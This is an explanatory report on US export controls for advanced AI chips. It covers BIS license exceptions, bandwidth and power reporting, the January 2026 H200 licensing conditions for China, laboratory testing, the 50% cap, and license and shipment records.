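At first, License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) also covered sales to countries that concerned BIS less than China did. Companies could use it without notifying anyone if the chips were going to a country in Country Groups D:1 or D:4, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the buyer had no parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. US customs therefore needed two codes for the exception, one of which was labeled "NAC" and "no notification required".

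In April 2024, BIS gave sales that require no notice a separate name, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA). *Update to License Code C68 (NAC) (NO notification required)* (2024) announced the change in customs code to exporters that August.

ACA covers the same chips as NAC. The company still needs a written purchase order, and the bans on particular users and uses still apply. For the countries ACA covers, the exception mainly saves time, because BIS's 2023 policy was already to presume approval of license applications.

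ACA also covers transfers within China, Macau and the other D:5 countries. Suppose a company in Shenzhen receives a thousand of the medium chips after a NAC notice that names it as the end user. It could later sell them to another company in China under ACA, with a purchase order but without telling BIS, so BIS might not know who ends up with the chips. The separate bans would still apply to the second buyer, but BIS would have no chance to check that buyer before the sale.

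### Changes since 2025

In January 2025, BIS widened License Exception ACA to match the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), the exception was to cover every destination except Macau and the D:5 countries, and to exclude companies based in those places. The rule, which BIS never enforced, also amended the NAC notification process. In August 2026, BIS's filing guidance still listed the same limits on items and parties for NAC notices.

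When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it restored the earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explains, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The wider version of ACA would have covered most buyers in those five countries, but the pre-2025 version would not, because the countries are outside D:1 and D:4. If the rescission returned ACA to its earlier reach, a seller of high-end gaming cards now needs a license for a Brazilian-owned buyer but could ship the same cards to a buyer in Saudi Arabia under ACA.

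The November rule's new control on data centers probably affects mid-range chips more. It applies to both 3A090.a and 3A090.b, and requires a license when the seller knows the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. BIS put this control in part 744 of the EAR. Under the November 2024 wording of the exceptions, NAC and ACA can override only one license requirement in that part, an older provision on buyers with a parent company in those places. A company could still use NAC to sell a few hundred of the medium chips to a Chinese cloud provider. But once the provider's data center supplied Chinese customers with the computing power of more than 4,000 of these chips, further sales to that data center would need a license.

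Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 fall outside 3A090, so the new control does not apply to them, no matter how many a data center installs.

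## Memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and power draw

NVIDIA's H100 and H200 have the same TPP and performance density because they use the same processor. The H200 has more memory and can read it faster. According to NVIDIA, it runs the language model Llama 2 70B at 1.9 times the H100's speed. A classification under 3A090 doesn't reflect this difference.

Since January 2026, a company that wants BIS to review a chip sale to China or Macau case by case has had to state the chip's TPP and four new figures: total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, copackaged DRAM capacity, and peak power consumption at maximum TPP. To qualify, the chip's total DRAM bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), but there is no limit on the other three new figures.

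Because the list leaves out performance density, BIS can't calculate the die area from the application, as it can from a NAC notice.

The table gives figures for three products. The H100 figures come from an NVIDIA data sheet. SXM modules are mounted on a server's main board, while the H200 NVL is a plug-in card.

| Product | TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory in the package (GB) | Maximum power (watts) |
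|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 15,832 | 3,350 | 1,028 | 80 | 700 |
| H200 SXM | 15,832 | 4,800 | 1,028 | 141 | 700 |
| H200 NVL | 13,368 | 4,800 | 1,028 | 141 | 600 |

(The H200's bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s matches the TPP threshold of 4,800 only by coincidence.)

### How BIS defines the two bandwidths

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, is a computer's working memory. BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate at which a chip exchanges data with all its DRAM. That DRAM includes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the chip's package and any memory chips outside it, such as the graphics memory (GDDR) on a gaming card. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that HBM has a very wide connection to the processor, while GDDR is slower but cheaper. NVIDIA began using HBM in its data center chips in 2016.

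Interconnect bandwidth covers a chip's links to equipment outside its package, such as other AI chips and the server's main processor. The company adds up the rates in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs. The H200 has 900 GB/s over NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between chips, and 128 GB/s over PCI Express, a standard connection to the rest of the computer. Both figures include both directions, so the total is 1,028 GB/s. Counting only one direction would give half that.

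Links between dies in the same package don't count toward interconnect bandwidth. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, have two large dies joined by a very fast link, which counts toward neither memory bandwidth nor interconnect bandwidth. This fits BIS's practice of treating a package as one chip.

Some chips can also read memory that belongs to another device, so the link to that device is both a route to DRAM and an interconnect. Under two BIS notes, a company that counts such a link in the interconnect bandwidth leaves it out of the total DRAM bandwidth. The DRAM total must include any bandwidth to DRAM not counted as interconnect bandwidth, wherever the memory is and however the chip reaches it.

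Suppose a chip exchanges 6,000 GB/s with its HBM and another 600 GB/s with memory in a separate box. The company would report 6,000 for DRAM and 600 for interconnect. If it argued that the second link wasn't an interconnect, it would have to report 6,600 for DRAM, which is over the 6,500 limit for case-by-case review. Under the notes, the link therefore has to be counted in one figure or the other. The notes also let designers add remote memory through the interconnect without getting closer to the DRAM limit, though BIS would still see the extra 600 in the application and could refuse the license.

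The notes are less clear about GDDR. It sits outside the package, so its connections are among the chip's inputs and outputs, but it isn't remote memory. On a literal reading, a company would count GDDR's bandwidth in both figures. BIS probably intends it to count only as DRAM bandwidth, since the definition of that term names GDDR.

These definitions were unchanged in the August 2026 copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. In November, BIS amended part 748, which contains them, so the wording may have changed since.

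### Why writing text depends on memory speed

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the chip typically uses every weight in the model. The weights don't fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so the chip has to read them from DRAM again for each token.

This puts a ceiling on the speed. If Llama 2 70B stores each weight in 8 bits, or one byte, the model takes up 70 gigabytes. For one conversation on an H200, the ceiling is:

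4,800 GB/s ÷ 70 GB per token = about 69 tokens per second

Reading the weights once takes the H200 about 14.6 milliseconds. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 140 billion operations per token. The H200 can perform 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, according to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA HGX H200 141GB 700W 8-GPU Board*, so it could finish them in about 0.07 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, and doubling the chip's TPP would make almost no difference to its speed. The H100's slower memory limits it to about 48 tokens per second.

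Real speeds are usually lower because the chip also has to read its stored record of the conversation, and because memory rarely reaches its advertised speed. Storing the weights in 16 bits doubles the data to read and lowers the maximum to about 34 tokens per second. Some models, however, use only part of their weights for each token, so the chip reads less. Some software also drafts several tokens with little computation and has the model check them together, which can raise speeds above the simple maximum.

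### Prompts, training and serving many users

Reading a prompt is different because the chip has all the tokens from the start and can process them together. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens, it might read the weights only once, in about 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about 140 milliseconds even at the H200's peak speed, so arithmetic speed limits how fast the chip can read the prompt. Training depends more on arithmetic for the same reason.

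Companies that run chatbots get some of the same benefit by serving many users at once. With 32 conversations in a batch, reading the weights once produces 32 tokens, one for each user. The chip's maximum output rises to about 2,200 tokens per second, although each user still gets at most 69. On an H200, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take equally long at about 206 conversations. Beyond that, TPP becomes the limit. An H100 needs about 295 conversations to reach the same point, because its arithmetic is just as fast but its memory is slower.

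Memory capacity often prevents batches that large, because the chip has to store a record of every conversation. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, an H100 has only 10 gigabytes left for these records, compared with 71 on an H200. In the test behind NVIDIA's 1.9-fold speedup, the H100 handled 8 conversations at a time and the H200 handled 32. Faster memory alone would explain a gain of about 1.4 times, so much of the rest probably came from the larger batch. The test used prompts of about 2,000 tokens and answers of only 128. Shorter prompts might have produced a bigger gain, because both chips have the same peak speed for the arithmetic that prompts require.

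BIS doesn't define copackaged DRAM capacity. The obvious reading is the amount of DRAM inside the chip's package, which for the H200 is 141 gigabytes. A gaming card with only GDDR would then have a capacity of zero, however much memory was on the card. BIS also doesn't explain whether a company should count memory that is installed but disabled.

Interconnect bandwidth matters when a model is too large for one chip. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, so at 8 bits per weight it needs 175 gigabytes, more than an H200 can hold. NVIDIA tested it on eight chips. Together, eight H200s can read 38,400 GB/s from memory, which would allow about 219 tokens per second for a single conversation. But when chips split the work on each token, they have to exchange partial results before they can continue, so slow links would waste much of that speed. Chips that train a model together also exchange large amounts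 of data.

### From the H20 to a bandwidth limit

NVIDIA's H20, which BIS restricted in April 2025, showed that a limit on arithmetic performance can fail to capture a chip's inference speed. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is about 15% of the H100's, but the think tank IFP reported that it was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. Its memory bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s is 19% higher than the H100's, which could by itself account for almost all of that advantage.

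IFP argued that inference had become part of building advanced AI models as well as running them. Developers use it to generate training data and to run models on practice tasks during reinforcement learning, and some finished models give better answers when they use more computing power for reasoning. BIS already controlled HBM sold separately, but not HBM inside a finished chip. IFP suggested either restricting data center chips that contain controlled HBM or adding memory bandwidth to the control parameters.

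In January 2026, BIS adopted a bandwidth limit that helps decide which license applications get case-by-case review. The limit doesn't bring any new chip under 3A090, so a chip with a low TPP and very fast memory can still fall outside that entry.

Some members of the U.S. Congress had already proposed going further. The November 2025 text of the GAIN AI Act would define advanced chips partly by these figures. A chip could qualify with a total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, or a combined 1,700 GB/s. The AI OVERWATCH Act, another bill, uses the same limits for the separate bandwidths and also has a limit for their sum. The H20's memory bandwidth is almost three times the DRAM limit. A limit on the sum also means a company gains less by reclassifying a link from one category to the other, because the total stays the same.

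A fixed limit on memory bandwidth would become restrictive more slowly than one on TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the memory size and bandwidth of NVIDIA's data center chips doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years, compared with 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic speed. As this gap widens, memory limits performance on more tasks, so TPP alone becomes a poorer guide to how quickly a chip can generate text.

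### What peak power means

The last figure on BIS's list is "peak power consumption at max TPP". Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so an H200 running at 700 watts uses 700 joules every second.

BIS doesn't define this figure either, and data sheets don't usually give it under that name. NVIDIA lists a maximum thermal design power of up to 700 watts for the H200, essentially the heat the cooling system must be able to remove. Lenovo Press calls the same 700 watts "Total Graphics Power" or "Continuous Electrical Design Point". A chip can briefly draw more than its continuous rating, and the rule doesn't address whether these spikes count.

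The words "at max TPP" leave unclear which power figure an exporter should report. The H200 has the same TPP with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but it might draw different amounts of power in the two modes. NVIDIA also describes the 700 watts as configurable, so an operator can set a lower limit. Most exporters will probably report the maximum from the data sheet. The January rule lists the other four figures among those an outside laboratory must be able to confirm, but it doesn't list power.

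### Why watts don't reveal the energy used per token

People sometimes describe the power figure as a disclosure of how much energy a chip uses for inference. That would be a different measurement, such as joules per token or per query. To calculate joules per token, one needs the chip's average power while it does the work and the number of tokens it produces per second:

energy per token = average power ÷ tokens per second

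An exporter's application contains neither number. The table shows how much the result can vary for one H200 running Llama 2 70B with 8-bit weights. It uses invented power levels and the theoretical maximum token rates given above.

| Use of the chip | Average power (watts) | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation, with the chip idle half the time | 250 | 34 | 7.3 |
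| One conversation, with the chip always busy | 400 | 69 | 5.8 |
| 32 conversations at once | 600 | 2,200 | 0.27 |
| 206 conversations at once | 700 | 14,100 | 0.05 |

The company would state 700 watts in every case, but the energy per token varies by a factor of about 150. Energy per query varies even more, because one answer might take 50 tokens and another 5,000. The calculation leaves out the energy used by cooling and the rest of the server.

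Peak power roughly limits the energy a chip can use over time. An H200 that stays within 700 watts uses at most 16.8 kilowatt-hours a day. But peak power doesn't limit the energy per token, since a chip can stay switched on while producing very few tokens.

No US export rule, published draft or bill appears to require exporters to state how much energy a chip uses for inference. The closest proposal, an amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would require reports on the power efficiency, speed, memory and die size of AI chips from Chinese companies such as Huawei and Cambricon. The reports would not cover US exports, and power efficiency isn't the same as the energy used for a particular inference task.

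### What BIS could do with the power figure

BIS didn't explain why it wants to know a chip's peak power. Its general reason for the January conditions was to make exports more transparent and to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

The rule uses peak power only to help identify a product. BIS compares an exporter's sales to China and Macau with its US sales of the same chip, and lists peak power among the specifications that describe the chip. The H200 SXM and H200 NVL have the same memory and interconnect figures but differ in TPP and power, so on a strict reading, a company selling the NVL card to China couldn't count US sales of the SXM module in the comparison.

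Power draw could also help BIS judge a chip's efficiency, though this use is inferred from the data BIS collects. The H200 SXM has about 22.6 points of TPP per watt. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the power consumption of NVIDIA's data center chips took about 15 years to double. Combined with their figure for 16-bit speed, this implies that performance per watt doubled roughly every 1.6 years. A buyer with a limited electricity supply could therefore get much more computation from newer chips, even if an older model had the same total TPP.

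An unusually low ratio of TPP to power might point to hidden capability. Suppose a company applies to export a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and a peak power of 700 watts, made with the same technology as the H200. The chip would have about half the H200's TPP per watt. The company might have disabled some of the arithmetic units, and BIS would want to know whether a buyer could turn them back on. The chip might also be inefficient, or use a lot of power for its memory. BIS couldn't tell which from the ratio alone, but the rule also requires applicants to explain any change in a model's specifications since launch or earlier shipments. If a company had lowered a chip's TPP but not its power, BIS could ask how it had done so.

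Officials could also compare a chip's power draw with the electricity supply of the data center that will receive it. A site with 10 megawatts could run at most about 14,300 H200 SXMs at full power, and fewer after allowing for cooling and other equipment. An order for 30,000 would suggest that the buyer planned to expand, store the chips or send some elsewhere.

The November 2026 rule sets its limit for data centers serving Chinese companies in computing power, not megawatts. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP can also apply across several sites if they share resources and workloads as a unified whole. It takes 758 H200s to exceed the limit, drawing about 0.53 megawatts at full power, or 2,404 A100s, which use up to 400 watts each and about 0.96 megawatts in total. An official couldn't tell from a site's electricity use whether it was over the limit without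 also knowing which chips were inside and whom they served.

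## What exporters must certify to sell H200-class chips to China

On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that the United States would let companies ship the H200 and similar chips to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) implemented this in a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. Under the rule, a company can avoid the presumption of denial by including nine certifications in its license application. They cover the chip, the company's US sales, the Chinese buyer's customers and security, and what the buyer does with AI models trained on the chips.

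A company that meets every condition may still not get a license, because BIS and the other reviewing agencies decide case by case. If an applicant omits the certifications and doesn't commit to supplying them before it exports, BIS reviews the application under the presumption of denial.

### Which sales qualify

A sale can get case-by-case review only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and is exported from the United States to an end user located in China or Macau. Shipping the same chip to the same buyer directly from a factory in Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. So does a shipment from the United States to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia.

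In the summary at the top of the rule, BIS says the chips must have been commercially available in the United States when it published the rule. The regulations don't contain this condition. A chip with a TPP of 20,000 that went on sale in June 2026 would qualify under the regulations but not under the summary. Regulations normally prevail over the explanation printed with them, although BIS could still refuse the license. The difference matters less because another condition limits exports to half of US sales, so a chip with no US sales couldn't be exported.

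### The nine certifications

| Subject | What the company gives BIS | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and US sales | Five performance figures, units shipped to US customers, and an explanation of any changes to the specifications | The company's records; a laboratory later checks four of the figures |
| US supply | Data showing that exports won't delay US orders or divert factory capacity | The company's records and forecasts |
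| 50% cap | Evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within half of US shipments | The company's sales records |
| Barred users and uses | Confirmation that the chips aren't for military, weapons or certain sanctioned users, who must not get remote access either | The company's own checks and the buyer's statements |
| Customer screening | A description of how the buyer screens its customers | The buyer |
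| Remote users | A list of cloud customers from China and seven other places | The buyer or another party to the sale |
| Cloud services | Verification that the buyer will limit access to the chips and to models trained on them | Mostly the buyer's promises |
| Physical security | A description of the buyer's security | Probably the buyer |
| Testing | Confirmation that a US laboratory will review every shipment | The company's promise, followed by the laboratory's certificate |

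The rule requires outside measurement only of the chip's capabilities. The exporter can count its past sales, and BIS can compare that count with shipping records. The exporter's statements about US supply are partly promises about the future. Most of what BIS learns about the buyer comes from the buyer, through the exporter.

The rule isn't clear about how thoroughly an exporter must check. For cloud services, the exporter "verifies" that the buyer complies, "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". That could mean inspecting the data center or asking the buyer to sign a letter. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considers appropriate.

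BIS expected little extra paperwork. It estimated that companies would file 100 more applications a year and spend 28.3 more hours on them in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Elsewhere in the same rule, BIS estimates 29.7 minutes for the standard application form alone. Either is little time to collect a cloud company's customer list or show that a factory in Taiwan has spare capacity.

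### US orders and factory capacity

The company must show that US customers have enough supply, and that it won't fill Chinese orders if that would delay existing or new orders for use in the United States. BIS takes normal delivery times into account. The condition covers all of the company's "advanced-node integrated circuits", so NVIDIA couldn't ship H200s to China if doing so delayed a US customer's order for newer Blackwell chips.

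The company must also certify that the exports won't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise produce similar or more advanced chips for US users. (A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs.) This is harder to show, because nobody can observe what a factory would have made instead, though order books and delivery times would help BIS judge. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, so NVIDIA could probably have used a production slot for one to make the other. The requirement is easiest to meet when a company sells chips it already has in stock.

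The capacity condition mentions only foundries, but high-bandwidth memory comes from separate memory makers. A company could therefore use scarce memory for Chinese orders without diverting foundry capacity. If that delayed a US order, it would still break the condition on delays.

### Working out the 50% cap

The applicant must show that the aggregate TPP of the product it exports to China or Macau will be no more than half the aggregate TPP of the same product it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. The US total covers the period from the first commercial shipment to the date of the license application.

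Suppose a company has shipped 400,000 units of a chip with a TPP of 15,000 to US customers. Those chips have an aggregate TPP of 6 billion, so the company can export chips with an aggregate TPP of up to 3 billion, or 200,000 units of the same chip. If it later applies again, both its US shipment total and its export total will have changed. The table assumes that earlier exports count against the cap, which is the natural reading.

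| Application | US shipments since launch | Half of US shipments | Already exported to China and Macau | Room for new exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 400,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| September | 460,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 80,000 |
| Following March | 480,000 | 240,000 | 230,000 | 10,000 |

The cap is loosest at first, because the company can count US sales from before the rule existed. As US buyers move to newer chips, the room for exports shrinks. Once the company uses up its allowance, it must sell two more chips in the United States for each one it exports.

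Chips that a US cloud company buys for a data center in Ireland don't count, because their end use is abroad. The text is less clear about chips that BIS has licensed for China but the exporter hasn't shipped yet. It refers to TPP "exported", so an exporter might argue that unused licenses don't count. It could then hold several licenses that each fit under the cap but together exceed it. BIS could prevent this by reviewing all of an exporter's licenses together.

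In the explanatory part of the rule, BIS describes the cap as 50% of the "product shipped", without mentioning TPP. For a single model the two methods give the same answer, because every unit has the same TPP. They differ only if a company counts different versions together. Suppose it has shipped 100,000 H200 SXM modules to US customers and wants to sell the slower H200 NVL card to China. Counting units, it could export 50,000 cards. Counting TPP, it could export about 59,200:

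(100,000 × 15,832 ÷ 2) ÷ 13,368 = 59,216

If BIS treats the two versions as different products, however, the company can't combine them, and the two methods agree again.

### Military users and the Pentagon's list

The exporter must certify that the chips aren't for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. The sale can't involve anyone on BIS's Entity List (its main list of restricted foreign companies) or anyone under certain US sanctions. None of these parties may use the chips remotely either.

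This certification doesn't exclude every company that the US government associates with the Chinese military. According to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the Defense Department has identified Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD as having ties to the Chinese military, yet BIS approved sales to all four. The certification uses the EAR's definitions of military users and doesn't mention the Defense Department's list of such companies. A seller could therefore truthfully sign it for a listed company that didn't meet the EAR's definitions.

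### Cloud customers and trained models

Many likely buyers rent out computing power, so BIS also asks about their customers. The exporter must get a description of the buyer's screening procedures and a list of intended remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The list includes companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

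For a large Chinese cloud company, this could mean listing almost every business that will rent the chips. The paragraph gives no procedure for adding businesses that sign up after BIS grants the license, though BIS could set one in the license. Customers from some other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Myanmar, don't have to be listed, but the bans on military and sanctioned users still apply to them.

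If the buyer provides cloud services, the exporter must also verify that the buyer won't transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license, or without BIS's authorization. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on other hardware.

Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing the weights of a model it trained on licensed H200s, because publication transfers the weights to people whom no license could list in advance. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights. BIS could authorize publication, but the rule doesn't specify when it would.

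The buyer also can't give barred parties remote access, directly or indirectly, to "any algorithm" trained on the chips. "Algorithm" presumably covers finished models. If so, a company that trained a chatbot on H200s would have to keep military users away from it, even if the chatbot ran entirely on Chinese chips. A buyer could screen a few hundred cloud customers, but screening everyone who uses a free chatbot is much harder, and the US exporter has little way to check whether the buyer does it.

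### What the laboratory checks

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the description in the license application. The exporter chooses the laboratory, gives BIS the laboratory's name and address, and submits its certificate.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, must test in US customs territory, and can't be controlled by a company from Macau, China or another country in Country Group D:5. It can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the transaction, and can't benefit from the export except through its testing fees. It also needs the expertise to check the chip's specifications.

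The regulations don't explicitly forbid the reverse, an exporter owning a stake in the laboratory, but BIS's explanation says that laboratories must be free from "any ties" to manufacturers or suppliers, which would rule out such a stake. The exporter still pays the laboratory, and because only a few companies are likely to need such tests, a laboratory that failed one customer's chips could lose much of its business.

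The laboratory must confirm that the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are "at or below" the stated specifications, so a chip slower than stated still passes. Peak power isn't on this list, although the laboratory may check other capabilities.

TPP is hard to test because it is a theoretical maximum, and the rule doesn't prescribe a method. Suppose the application states a TPP of 15,832 and the laboratory's fastest program reaches the equivalent of 12,000. Real programs never quite reach the peak, so this result is consistent with the stated figure, but also with a peak of 17,000. A result above 15,832 would prove the application wrong. To confirm the figure, the laboratory would also have to find out how many arithmetic units are active, how fast their clock can run, and whether a buyer could turn on any disabled units.

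BIS allows the laboratory to test a representative sample instead of every chip, as long as the laboratory chooses the sample. BIS sets no minimum sample size. Sampling works well for checking whether a whole model is faster than stated, because any chip would reveal it, but it is less reliable for finding a few faster chips in a shipment. If 50 chips in a shipment of 10,000 were faster than stated, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

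Testing may also do less for security than BIS suggested. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) quotes a BIS press release that describes the tests as verifying the product's "performance and security". The regulations require the laboratory to confirm technical capabilities and functions, but don't mention a security test.

BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use the laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they notify BIS that they have chosen another qualified laboratory. If NVIDIA and AMD used the same laboratory, BIS could suspend case-by-case review for both companies with one letter disqualifying it.

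### Why the chips travel through the United States

TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan. Under the January rule, NVIDIA has to bring them to the United States before selling them to China, because only exports from the United States get case-by-case review and the laboratory has to test the chips there.

This detour also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States before going on to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) gives the tariff as the reason for the route. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so taxing the chips when they enter the country may also have been legally safer than taxing them when they leave.

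*Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the payment as a 25% cut of NVIDIA's sales. That amount may differ from the tariff, which is 25% of a chip's customs value. If a chip had a customs value of $20,000 and NVIDIA sold it for $30,000, the tariff would be $5,000, while 25% of the sale price would be $7,500.

The January rule doesn't mention the tariff or require exporters to certify that they have paid it. If the government abolished the tariff, BIS's conditions would still require the chips to pass through the United States. BIS presents the testing as a check on performance, but requiring it in US customs territory also makes the tariff harder to avoid.

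### Licenses sought and granted

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential, but in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records of NVIDIA's and AMD's applications in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). As of May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips across 21 applications, according to the Associated Press. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had asked to sell.

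Many approvals were for exactly 75,000 chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists that number for NVIDIA's sales to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and for AMD's sales to the ride-hailing company DiDi and to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The approvals for Baidu and BYD were smaller, at 43,000 and 4,000 chips. BIS seems to have capped each supplier's sales to each buyer at 75,000 chips, a limit that isn't in the January rule.

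NVIDIA applied in December 2025 to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated article on a local news site. If that is right, BIS approved about 17% of that number.

AMD's three approvals for DiDi and the two subsidiaries total 225,000 chips. To export all of them under the 50% cap, AMD would need to have shipped at least 450,000 MI325Xs for use in the United States. BIS should know from AMD's applications whether it had shipped that many.

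The House committee criticized BIS for approving sales to companies on the Pentagon's list, and said that NVIDIA had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. BIS replied that it had a long record of telling Congress about approvals and rejections, and that its January rule added significant security requirements.

Accounts differ on how BIS applied those requirements. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three anonymous people who said Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc notes. NVIDIA described the process as slow, with strict conditions and more than half a year of review and licensing. Both accounts could be true, since Kessler may have pressed staff after months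 of delay.

### Chips shipped and held back

The records released by the committee list the approved licenses as "Approved, not shipped". In May 2026, about ten Chinese companies had US permission to buy H200s but none had received any, according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

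By then, China's own import limits seem to have been a bigger obstacle than US licensing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a report that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited quantities of H200s for training AI models. China might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, less than a quarter of the combined number of H200s and MI325Xs that BIS had approved. Officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running models.

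James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China also wanted most of each company's US-licensed chips to stay outside the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the US rule, which allows case-by-case review only for end users in China or Macau. Placing the chips in Hong Kong could satisfy both governments, because it is outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

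In early November, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. This figure is hard to reconcile with others. AMD's licenses covered at least 225,000 of the chips BIS had approved by May, which leaves at most about 655,000 for NVIDIA. A stock of 600,000 would mean that NVIDIA had shipped nearly all of them, unless BIS approved many more later. Yet NVIDIA called its shipments "limited" and reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips.

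Sales in another quarter or chips that arrived by other routes could explain some of the difference, but the 600,000 figure may be too high. There is stronger evidence that tens of thousands of chips reached mainland companies. AsiaOne cites one person who said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Demand continued, and by the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Buyers who couldn't get chips through official channels also turned to intermediaries. BIS's certifications don't stop these purchases because they apply to licensed sales.

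On November 17, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China. She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before, and BIS had just restricted remote access to chips abroad. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further restrictions on sales of older NVIDIA chips to China were needed. BIS said the same day that the January rule remained the basis for its H200 licensing.

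### Smaller chipmakers

The conditions suit NVIDIA and AMD better than a start-up. If NVIDIA has sold a million H200s in the United States, it can seek to export 500,000. A start-up that has sold 2,000 chips there can export 1,000, and one whose first customers are in China can't export any. The start-up also has to pay for laboratory tests, gather supply data and investigate buyers, with far fewer sales to cover the costs.

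BIS could reply that the percentage cap is the same for everyone, and that it wants to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A US company of any size that sold most of its advanced chips to China would work against that aim. This argument justifies the cap better than it justifies the fixed costs, which BIS could reduce for small shipments without letting China buy more than the United States.

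When BIS wrote the rule, it didn't analyze the effects on small businesses. Export control rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite public comments, and BIS said this meant it didn't have to do that analysis. The license records released in November cover only NVIDIA and AMD, so they don't show whether any smaller company applied.

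## What chip factories and packagers must confirm

Most companies that design advanced chips don't own a factory. They send a design file to a foundry such as TSMC, which prints the circuits on silicon wafers. The foundry or a separate packaging company then cuts the wafers into dies and mounts the dies in packages. A factory in Taiwan that ships finished chips to a designer abroad has to classify them under the EAR and get a license if they need one. But it may know the chips' performance only from what the designer tells it.

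BIS addressed this problem in January 2025 with what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Factories and packagers must now treat any logic chip made on an advanced process as a controlled data center chip unless a party that BIS accepts confirms that it is not one. In some cases that party counts transistors instead of calculating TPP.

### What a factory could see before 2025

A factory knows the area of every die it makes and the process it used. TPP also depends on the number of arithmetic units on the die, their clock speed and the bit lengths they handle. The design file contains some of this information, but BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that performance can be hard to judge from such a file, and that a factory's contract with the designer may forbid the factory to examine it. If another company packages the dies, the factory also can't see whether several modest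 dies are combined into one powerful chip.

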